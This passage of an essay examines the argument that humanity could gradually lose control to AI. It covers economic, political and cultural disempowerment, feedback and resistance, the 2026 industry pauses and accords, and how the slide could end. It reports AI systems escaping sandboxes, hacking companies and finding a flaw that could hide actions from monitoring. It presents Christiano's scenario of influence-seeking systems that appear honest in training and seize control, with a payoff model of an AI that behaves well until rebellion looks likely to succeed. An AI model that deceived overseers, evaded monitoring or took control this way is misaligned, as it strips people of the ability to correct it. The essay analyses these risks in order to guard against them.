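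Duvenaud's more recent example is OpenAI's attempt to retire an older model, GPT-4o, when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and OpenAI gave in. Duvenaud expects people to campaign in the same way for AI systems to have rights and resources. But he concedes that these users were not disempowered, because they got what they wanted.

Davidson objects that people would still pay for most culture even if AI produced it, so producers would have to give them what they want. He also argues that others would see that people harmed by what they watched or read were doing badly, and would copy those doing well. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want. He claims that people running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are.

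A commenter on the essay added a point in Davidson's favour. If AI becomes so good at holding people's attention that more money hardly improves the result, a pro-human campaign with 1% of the funding could be almost as engaging as its rivals with 99%. People would then choose the message they found more appealing.

Learning from other people's mistakes works best when the harm is quick and affects only some people. You can see within a year that a friend who is always on his phone is doing worse than one who isn't. But if a popular idea gradually led a whole society to stop caring about its control over the government, there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

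### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people still live well but have less and less influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs:

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but control a shrinking share of resources | People cannot afford enough food, land or energy |
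| State | People still vote, but AI systems do most of the governing | The state ignores or suppresses people, under laws they cannot understand |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI produces most of what people see and hear | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |

People could easily miss a relative loss of control. Suppose they start out controlling all the wealth in an economy that grows by 10% a year, but their own wealth grows by only 5% because the rest of the growth goes to AI-run organisations that nobody controls. After 60 years, people would be almost 19 times as rich but would control only 6% of the economy.

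Many people would accept that bargain. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold decisions from AI systems that are wiser than people and want what is good for them, like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. Duvenaud agrees that machines may eventually run most things, as long as people would approve of the results if asked. Kulveit and colleagues consider even a comfortable version an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards the things they value. The two sides disagree more about whether people could still change course if the decisions were bad than about who should make them.

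Relative disempowerment could become absolute if people had to compete with machines for something scarce. Duvenaud imagined a few dozen people living happily on an acre of land in a far richer world. The same land and energy could run millions of digital minds, and the machine part of society might come to see these people as selfish. When Wiblin asked why machines would bother with the Earth when the rest of the solar system was available, Duvenaud compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government could protect the whole forest, but without one, whoever lives at its edge has a reason to take the next piece. People would therefore need an agreement that bound every AI-run organisation, and they would need to make it while they still had bargaining power.

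### When one remedy strains another

Governments could respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve a problem in the economy by making people more dependent on the state. An invented country shows how. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 2,000 |
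| Wages | 600 | 20 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 180 | 6 |
| Tax on owners' income, at 30% before and 50% after | 120 | 990 |
| Basic income paid to workers and former workers | 0 | 800 |
| Their total income after tax | 420 | 814 |

These people now have almost twice as much money, but financial leverage has shifted from them to the state. Taxes on their wages used to supply 60% of the government's revenue and now supply 0.6%. If everyone stopped work for a month, the government would lose half a billion dollars in tax, compared with at least $15 billion before. If the government stopped paying the basic income, people would lose 98% of what they live on.

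Duvenaud expects politics to become nastier too. A baker isn't hurt by his neighbour's success, but if they both lived on payments from the same fund, every dollar she got could have been his. Duvenaud fears people would argue that their neighbours' way of life deserved less money than their own, and that this would undermine tolerance. A law that gave everyone the same amount would prevent many of these disputes, but the government would still have to decide who qualified and whether parents received more for each additional child.

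Davidson suggests giving people wealth instead of an income. The government would tax AI companies, give everyone money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5% return, a person would need $600,000 in investments to receive $30,000 a year. People would then no longer have to defend their income politically every year. They would still depend on the state to some extent, because a government could seize their investments, but taking property from millions of owners is harder than cutting a payment in the next budget.

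Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem elsewhere. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they can read. Giving voters more direct power over the government lets anyone who can manipulate them steer the government too. Relying on another institution in this way is not always a mistake. Norwegians could reasonably trust their government with the oil money because they could still vote it out.

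### Advisers that tell the truth

If everyone had an AI adviser loyal only to them, it could warn a voter that a popular new law would make her next vote worth less, or tell a saver that she was missing the AI boom. Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope.

Davidson thinks they would be especially useful to the dozens of people who run the leading governments and AI companies. These people would know if they were about to lose power, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation, as it could between the two translation agencies. Davidson believes all people could lose power even if engineers had solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than a tiny group seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

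Duvenaud replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. He adds that governments may not let people have fully loyal advisers. Almost everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help someone build a bomb. A government might also want it to refuse to help organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have advisers that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version.

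Davidson tried to make the best case for the other side and found other ways advisers could fail. People might prefer an AI system that flatters them, and companies might stop selling truthful ones. Claude users gave more thumbs-ups to conversations that risked disempowering them, which is a small sign that this could happen. Governments might also be unable to verify each other's AI. To check that a rival's system would keep a promise, a country's own AI would have to inspect the rival's code and training data, and the rival would refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would leak its secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected but still thought these failures were unlikely. He argued that AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that this honesty might carry over to things they can't.

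The two sides also mean different things by "aligned" AI. Davidson imagines AI systems that tell people the truth and serve their interests. Kulveit says his argument applies to AI systems that do what their developers want, and agrees it would fail if AI carried out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. An insurance company's AI system could be honest with the company and still help it reject as many claims as the law allows. A customer's own adviser could explain exactly what the company was doing, but to stop it she would still need a court that would hear her case, a government that needed her vote, or a competitor that wanted her money.

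## Whether people would notice and stop

Even an honest AI adviser would be of little use to people who could not agree on how to respond to its warnings. Premise 3 of the slippery-slope argument holds that people will not stop in time. They could fail in much the same ways that a fishing village can fail to prevent overfishing. The villagers may not notice that fish are getting scarcer, because each year's catch is only slightly smaller than the last. They may notice but keep fishing, because other crews will catch any fish that one crew spares. Or they may agree on a quota only when too few fish are left to breed.

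People might fail to stop a gradual loss of control to AI for the same reasons a fishing village might fail to stop overfishing. Counting the fish helps only if the villagers haven't noticed the decline. If the crews can't agree to fish less, they need a rule that binds every boat. If the village reacts slowly, it needs to decide while fish are still plentiful when it will stop.

People who delegate work to AI may have less time to reverse the decision than they think. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists, trains no new ones because AI reads the scans, and loses 10% of those who remain each year. If it needs at least 300 to teach a new generation, it will have too few in the twelfth year. If nobody worries until half of them have gone, the country will have about five years left to agree on a remedy and start it.

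### Feedback that checks the risk

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that people would not watch such a decline passively. Jedlička examines two gradual scenarios: that of Kulveit and colleagues, and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

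Jedlička's main complaint is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, which strengthens whatever caused it, as when AI companies spend their profits on lobbying for laws that let them earn more. They leave out negative feedback, which weakens its cause, as when people who lose their jobs to AI vote for a party that restricts it. He blames technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's idea that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

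A simple model shows how much negative feedback could matter. Suppose ten steps separate a society from a point of no return. Each year it has a 20% chance of taking the next step and some chance of undoing the last one:

| Chance each year of undoing the last step | Average time to the point of no return |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 years |
| 10% | 90 years |
| 20% | 275 years |
| 30% | 1,600 years |

Backlash delays the point of no return by anywhere from a few decades, if it is weak, to many centuries, if it is strong. A forecast that leaves it out could therefore be badly wrong. But the society still reaches that point eventually in every row of the table, because it can move forward again after each step back.

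### How people might push back

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect a slide toward loss of control. One is that people act on their interpretation of events, which can have real effects even if it is wrong. Customers who think a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers may turn against AI if they blame it for layoffs caused by bad management. But people might also interpret a real loss of control as progress, and so not object to it.

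Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil the data that companies train models on. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may resist more effectively than earlier ones, since many are skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to organise in defence of AI.

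Early choices can become hard to reverse, which economists call *lock-in*. Before the American Civil War, US railways used more than twenty track widths. The Union's victory helped make one width the standard, and changing it afterwards would have meant rebuilding the network. Lock-in can support either side of the argument about AI. A tax office that dismisses its inspectors and rebuilds its procedures around AI cannot easily go back. But a law that requires a judge to approve every search warrant also becomes hard to remove once the police, courts and defence lawyers have built their routines around it.

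The European Union has strict AI laws and China has binding rules, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. Because of such differences, Jedlička doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. Comparison with a country that delegated to AI slowly would also help its neighbours notice their own decline. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that if cautious countries give up economic growth, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

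The last mechanism is psychological. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and others in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and sought comfort from them when their mothers left. People who grow attached to AI may defend it, as GPT-4o's users did. But people who feel that someone is taking away their freedom often fight to get it back, which psychologists call *reactance*, so adults raised by an AI nanny could be loyal to it or rebel against it.

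Jedlička believes these forces could combine in a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people would cause because they expected a technological singularity. Many writers use *technological singularity* for the moment when AI starts to improve itself beyond human understanding. The social singularity could come first, and might even prevent the technological one.

Jedlička predicts conflict, but he does not claim that it would make people safe. A government that crushed a revolt against AI might emerge stronger and delay change for decades. He also accepts that society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that people might not survive this technology just because they survived earlier ones. He does not say how likely any of his mechanisms is, or when it would prevail. His critique makes a smooth loss of control less plausible,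 but society could also lose control amid conflict.

### Whether resistance gets weaker

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered "Not necessarily." They argue that AI weakens the institutions through which people would resist. If voters ask the state to protect their jobs, AI companies can spend their growing profits on changing the law and public opinion. AI surveillance could also stop protests before they start.

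In the ten-step model, this means that steps become harder to undo as the society takes more of them. Suppose the chance of undoing a step is 30% a year until the society has taken five steps, and zero afterwards. The average time to the point of no return then falls from 1,600 years to about 173.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, but they are less deterministic than he suggests, because they describe what will happen by default and think people can still intervene. The real disagreement is about timing. If people rebelled when AI had taken a tenth of all jobs, their government would still rely on their taxes and on human police officers, but it might need neither once AI had taken nine tenths.

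### Machine breakers and arms control

Jedlička cites two English revolts as evidence that people organise against machines that threaten their livelihoods. Textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. These workers noticed the threat and coordinated, but they did not stop mechanisation. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

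The Luddites' defeat weakens one argument for the gradual scenario, which is that governments' need for human soldiers helps protect protesters. The British government used human soldiers against the Luddites, and the soldiers generally obeyed. This suggests that the need for soldiers protects protesters less than the argument assumes, and that replacing soldiers with machines might change less than it predicts. The Luddites also faced mill owners who wanted profits and customers who wanted cheap cloth, and opponents of AI would face similar opposition from everyone it serves well. But humanity kept control over its future after the Luddites lost, because people still owned, ran and repaired the machines.

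People had more success in limiting nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how the United States and the Soviet Union kept building bigger weapons and better defences after it was clear that neither could win a nuclear war. This destabilised the balance between them, and they responded with treaties. One limited missile defences, another abolished a whole class of missiles, and others reduced the number of long-range weapons.

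The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other to follow the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because they could check compliance. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. They add, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital, and that it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

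Delegation would be even harder to limit, because satellites cannot detect that a manager has stopped reading what he signs. The nuclear treaties also came late, when both countries could already destroy each other, but people cannot restore a lost profession the way they can dismantle a warhead. Even successful agreements end. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

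### The brakes of 2026

In the same month, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. People who fear competition would predict this.

The summer's events pushed companies the other way. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most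 powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. More brakes followed:

| Date in 2026 | Brake | What came before it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August (reported) | OpenAI pauses frontier training | A model escapes its sandbox | OpenAI decides when to resume |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model gains limited internet access | Training resumes on 1 October |
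| 28 September | OpenAI shelves its model GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raise safety concerns | OpenAI can still develop other models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Months of reported AI hacks | The accord is voluntary |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | Smaller research projects continue |

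People noticed that something was wrong, but often months late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations only when its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. If companies can overlook break-ins for that long, they could easily overlook a slow decline in how carefully their employees check AI's work.

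The companies found it easier to agree than to act. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) named competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The article also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

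The White House accord calls on each company to control its models, check those controls with an internal team, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it includes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make compliance easier to check, but companies would not break any law by missing them.

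### Six weeks in a faster race

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a company can slow down without being forced to. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although one day's trading may reflect other news.

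The delay looks smaller given METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at twice its old speed could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 77% more progress in a year than before. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old pace. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

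Amodei does want companies to imitate each other's safety measures. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Competition for staff thus makes companies more careful, which is the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages others to race too.

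Any law would have to overcome disagreement about who would benefit from it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. A large company can spread the cost of an audit over millions of users, but a small firm with a dozen specialised models may not be able to afford an audit for each. Safety advocates answer that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

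### Harm without an incident

OpenAI's two training pauses each followed a visible incident. Anthropic says its own delay did not. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying there was not even a credible concern that an incident had occurred. But the delay came after months of disclosures about AI hacking, including Anthropic's own, and these may have led the company to raise its standards. A person's warning can have a similar effect. The September agreement came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI threatened humanity.

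Gradual loss of control might never produce a single event that alerts people to it. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it runs on time and does not crash. A plane crash, such as that of Air France Flight 447, gives investigators something to examine. But if a country's loan officers slowly forget how to judge a loan, there is no comparable event to investigate, and each wrongly refused customer sees only their own refusal.

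The accord and pauses of 2026 also did little to limit delegation to AI, because the accord deals with threats such as hacking and biological weapons, and the pauses dealt with training. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered a new version of the website America.gov, with an AI chatbot to help people find government services, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The chatbot may be very useful, and nobody would call it an incident. But if it eventually replaced the offices where people now ask for help, they could struggle to find a service that it failed to mention.

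Even a pause can involve new delegation to AI. During its September pause, OpenAI relied partly on teams of AI agents to find security flaws. The agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found flaws that nobody had known about, which probably made the company safer. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found other flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word.

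These events count against the strongest form of premise 3, that competition makes any restraint impossible. They give much less reason to expect restraint when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Without an incident, people would need some other warning, such as a measurement that sets off an alarm.

### Measures of human influence

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much of the most popular content people still create and how many people form close relationships with AI. For politics, they would track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand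 them. RAND's warning signs, such as how often people override an AI's recommendations, could show the same trends inside a single organisation.

Small changes in definition could make any of these measures useless. Suppose a company counts a decision as human if an employee signs it. At first, employees study each case and write the decision themselves, but ten years later AI writes every decision and they only sign. In both years, the company records that AI makes 0% of its decisions. Override rates are just as easy to distort, because if managers require employees to override 5% of recommendations, employees can meet the target by changing details that don't matter.

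A warning system can also miss a gradual loss of control if it compares each year only with the year before. Suppose a government investigates whenever AI's share of decisions rises by more than five percentage points in a year. If the share rises by four points a year, it goes from 20% to 100% in 20 years without triggering an investigation. The government could detect the rise by comparing every year with the same starting year.

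People who noticed AI's role growing would still have to decide how large a change is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the questions researchers have not answered. Until they do, any threshold will be partly a guess, and people who profit from delegation will have good arguments for moving it. A threshold also achieves nothing unless someone is required to act when AI crosses it.

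### Limits fixed in advance

Several proposals from late 2026 would require people to act. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that the US government be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

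The 60-to-90-day pause is most directly relevant to gradual loss of control, because it would slow the rate at which companies hand AI research over to AI. If a company needs four months to build each model with the help of the last one, it builds three a year. With a 60-day pause before each, it would build two. People would have more time to study each model before the company used it to build the next.

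Exceptions could gradually remove the benefit of a required 60-day pause. A regulator might reasonably let companies use a new model immediately to fix a dangerous security flaw. It might then exempt safety research, which often overlaps with research that makes models more capable. Companies might also describe large improvements as updates to an old model, which would need no pause. After a few years, the law could still require the pause while most development continued without it.

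A limit on how much smarter AI may be than people could rise without anyone amending it. If the limit compares AI with people who use AI tools, it rises whenever better tools make those people more capable. UA.News describes the proposed limits as flexible. Flexibility would let people correct a badly chosen number, but it would also let companies bargain over the number every year.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. Anthropic's dropped pledge shows how easily a limit can disappear when the organisation it restrains can repeal it. A law is harder to repeal. Lawmakers could strengthen such a law by making every exception expire after a year unless an independent body renews it. Defenders of the limit would then not have to fight to remove each exception.

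### Decisions reserved for people

Another approach is to ban AI from making certain decisions, such as whether to imprison someone or fire a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI's ownership of assets. In November Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Almost anyone could sign such a pact, because people could interpret the principle according to their own view of what control requires.

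A rule that reserves a decision for humans can lose its effect even if the rule never changes. Suppose the law says that only a judge may decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge hears 15 cases a day and spends 24 minutes on each. The court buys an AI system that summarises the evidence, and raises her load to 30 cases a day, at 12 minutes each. After the system has worked well for a few years, the court raises it to 60 cases, at 6 minutes each. The judge still makes every decision, but she now only has time to read the AI's summaries.

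The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* warns that "human in the loop" can become merely a reassuring phrase if the person cannot understand the system's reasoning, test its conclusions or step in quickly enough. A rule that reserved decisions for people would therefore have to protect those abilities as well as require a person's signature. For example, it could guarantee a judge 20 minutes per case and access to the original evidence.

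Lawmakers may also exempt decisions from the rule, starting with the easiest. They might first let AI release defendants accused of minor offences, then those it considers almost certain to return for trial. If they exempt 5% of the remaining cases every year, people will decide only 36% of cases after 20 years.

Some limits on AI create groups with a reason to defend them. If a law requires radiologists to check 25% of all scans, hospitals have to employ radiologists, universities have to train them, and their professional association will object when a minister proposes lowering the requirement to 20%. The association may be acting partly to protect its members' jobs, and would probably object even if the AI had become reliable enough for 20% to suffice. But its members would know what the checks had found, and they would not need an incident to start paying attention.

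## How a gradual loss of control could end

If every such limit failed, hospitals would stop checking scans, judges would sign whatever an AI system drafted, and governments would no longer need anyone's taxes. People would then have very little influence. Premise 4 of the slippery-slope argument is the further claim that this end state is catastrophic and irreversible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes three outcomes that would count as existential. Humans could die out, civilisation could collapse so badly that the survivors never rebuild it, or people could live on, perhaps in comfort, with no way to regain influence over their future. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. A worldwide blackout could wreck the economy without ending civilisation, and civilisation could end without killing everyone, because people live all over the globe and some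 depend very little on modern technology.

The total risk has two parts. If *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation that AI helps to cause, and *Q* is the chance that humanity then avoids all three outcomes, then

P(existential outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without *C*).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, and humanity has a 95% chance of coming through it if it does. The chance that it happens and humanity doesn't come through is then 1%. If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose control without any such catastrophe, the total risk is 4%, and someone who considered only catastrophes would miss three quarters of it.

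### Collapse after many small harms

The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* view and contrasts it with an *accumulative* view, in which many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a shock it would once have survived causes permanent collapse. These harms can come from many different AI systems, none of which needs to be very powerful.

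An invented city shows how this could work. An AI system manages the stocks of food and fuel that get the city through blackouts. In any year, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of a blackout that outlasts ten days' supplies, and the chance doubles with each day that the city takes off its stocks. Storage costs money, so the system recommends cutting the stocks by one day, and later by another:

| Days of supplies | Chance each year of running out | Chance of running out within 100 years |
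|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9% |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 18% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 32% |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 54% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 96% |

Blackouts haven't become longer or more common, but a six-day blackout that would once have been a nuisance now leaves the city without food. The managers may not notice the danger, because even with five days' supplies, the city has a 73% chance of getting through the next ten years without running out. They could take ten years without a shortage as proof that the cuts were safe.

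Kasirzadeh gives the example of a "perfect storm" in 2040, which she calls MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices, including refrigerators, to attack power grids and communication networks. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

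Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of deepfakes, people distrust one another, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society had been living with all of the earlier harms, but each of them makes the blackout worse.

Engineers could not prevent such a collapse just by making each AI system reliable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a complex, tightly connected system can combine into a disaster even when every part seems to work as intended. Kasirzadeh therefore wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators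 look for risks to the whole system. For decisive risks, she would rely more on central control, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses this distinction to argue that Cappelen and colleagues' model of four survival stories needs to be more complicated. If weaker systems can together wear society down, a technical plateau would protect people from a superintelligence but not from this gradual damage.

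### The flash crash and the recovery

The American stock market went through something like an accumulative collapse on 6 May 2010, though on a much smaller scale. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report on the flash crash, the main share indices were already down more than 4% when they suddenly plunged. Some securities had so few buyers and sellers left that trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. Regulators blamed a big trade in share-index futures made on an already bad day, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The same trade might have done little on a calmer day.

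Eisenpress cites the crash as a warning about handing control to algorithms, but leaves out the recovery. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price steadied. Traders paused to check their data. By about 3 pm most securities were trading at sensible prices again, and most recovered most or all of their losses by the end of the day, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020). After the market closed, the exchanges and Finra, which oversees brokers, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of 2.40 pm. Some investors still lost money because they had sold at low prices in trades that were not cancelled.

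The market recovered from the flash crash because the things it depended on still worked. Traders had some idea of what companies were worth without relying on the algorithms, power and telephones were working, and the exchanges had the authority to cancel the worst trades. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, the power is off, nobody can tell real documents from fakes, and few people trust the authorities. The market's recovery therefore does not refute her argument, but it does suggest that these supports should be protected. It also suggests that automation can make a system more resilient, since no person could have ordered the five-second trading pause in time.

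A collapse like the one in 2040 would destroy humanity only if several other things were also true:

1. *The shock reaches nearly every country.* This has good support. Kasirzadeh points to Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.
2. *Attempts at repair fail everywhere.* This has weak support. Her scenario contains almost no successful resistance or correction, which is Jedlička's complaint about it, and societies did repair most of the damage that Covid-19 did to their supply chains.
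3. *The survivors can never rebuild.* This has hardly any support. They would not have to restore today's institutions or technology, only enough to give humanity a future worth having. A slow recovery is not a permanent failure either. A collapse that lasted 300 years would be terrible, but people could still come out of it.
4. *For extinction, something also kills the people who depend least on modern technology.* A blackout would not do this. An engineered disease might, and Kasirzadeh's scenario includes AI-assisted bioterrorism, but then the disease would do most of the killing and the lost resilience would matter less.

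Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more closely connected. That explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. The evidence fits much better with a weaker version of her hypothesis that she also mentions, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

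### Takeover of a society that depends on AI

The second ending requires AI systems that act against people. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure in two parts. He thought the usual picture of a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong.

In the first part of the scenario, AI makes it easier to pursue goals that are hard to measure, but it helps much more with goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether it has succeeded. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints and make people feel safe may end up hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. An investor may believe she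 is using her profits to improve the world when her advisers have only persuaded her that she is.

For a while people notice such failures and choose better measures. As society grows more complicated, they find this too hard and hand it to AI systems as well, which pursue some measure of their own. Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", expects no clear moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. In the end, human reasoning no longer has much effect on where society goes.

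The second part, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. An official who wants to steal from the treasury might do excellent work for years to get promoted to a post where he can reach the money. Similarly, an AI system that sought influence would do well in training, because developers deploy the systems that do well. If developers tested for honesty, they might select the systems that were best at appearing honest. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would unless developers took care to prevent it.

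At first these systems would make themselves useful. But as people handed over more work, society would reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems would then have more to gain from taking control than from behaving well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems would fail, creating conditions that other systems had never encountered, and those systems would fail too. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would probably be unable to get rid of the systems. The change could also be bloodless, as when a general gives an order and finds that his automated army ignores it.

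Gradual delegation could make it easier for an AI system to take control suddenly. Whether a clever AI system could win a conflict depends on how much power it has at the start, and a society that keeps delegating to AI gives it that power little by little, getting something useful in return each time.

Years of good behaviour might be poor evidence of safety. Suppose a system puts a value of 1 on carrying on as it is, 2 on taking control, and 0 on being shut down. If a rebellion would succeed with probability *p* and otherwise end in shutdown, the system gains by rebelling only when 2*p* > 1, or *p* > ½. If delegation raised *p* from 1% to 20% and then to 49%, the system would behave perfectly the whole time, but it would rebel at 51%.

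The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke in while OpenAI could still switch them off, and people learned from the attack. If early systems usually misbehave while they can still be stopped, society will get warnings before it depends on them too heavily to act. Christiano feared, however, that people might handle small failures so well that they never see a medium-sized one that would make them respond.

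### How long the slow part would last

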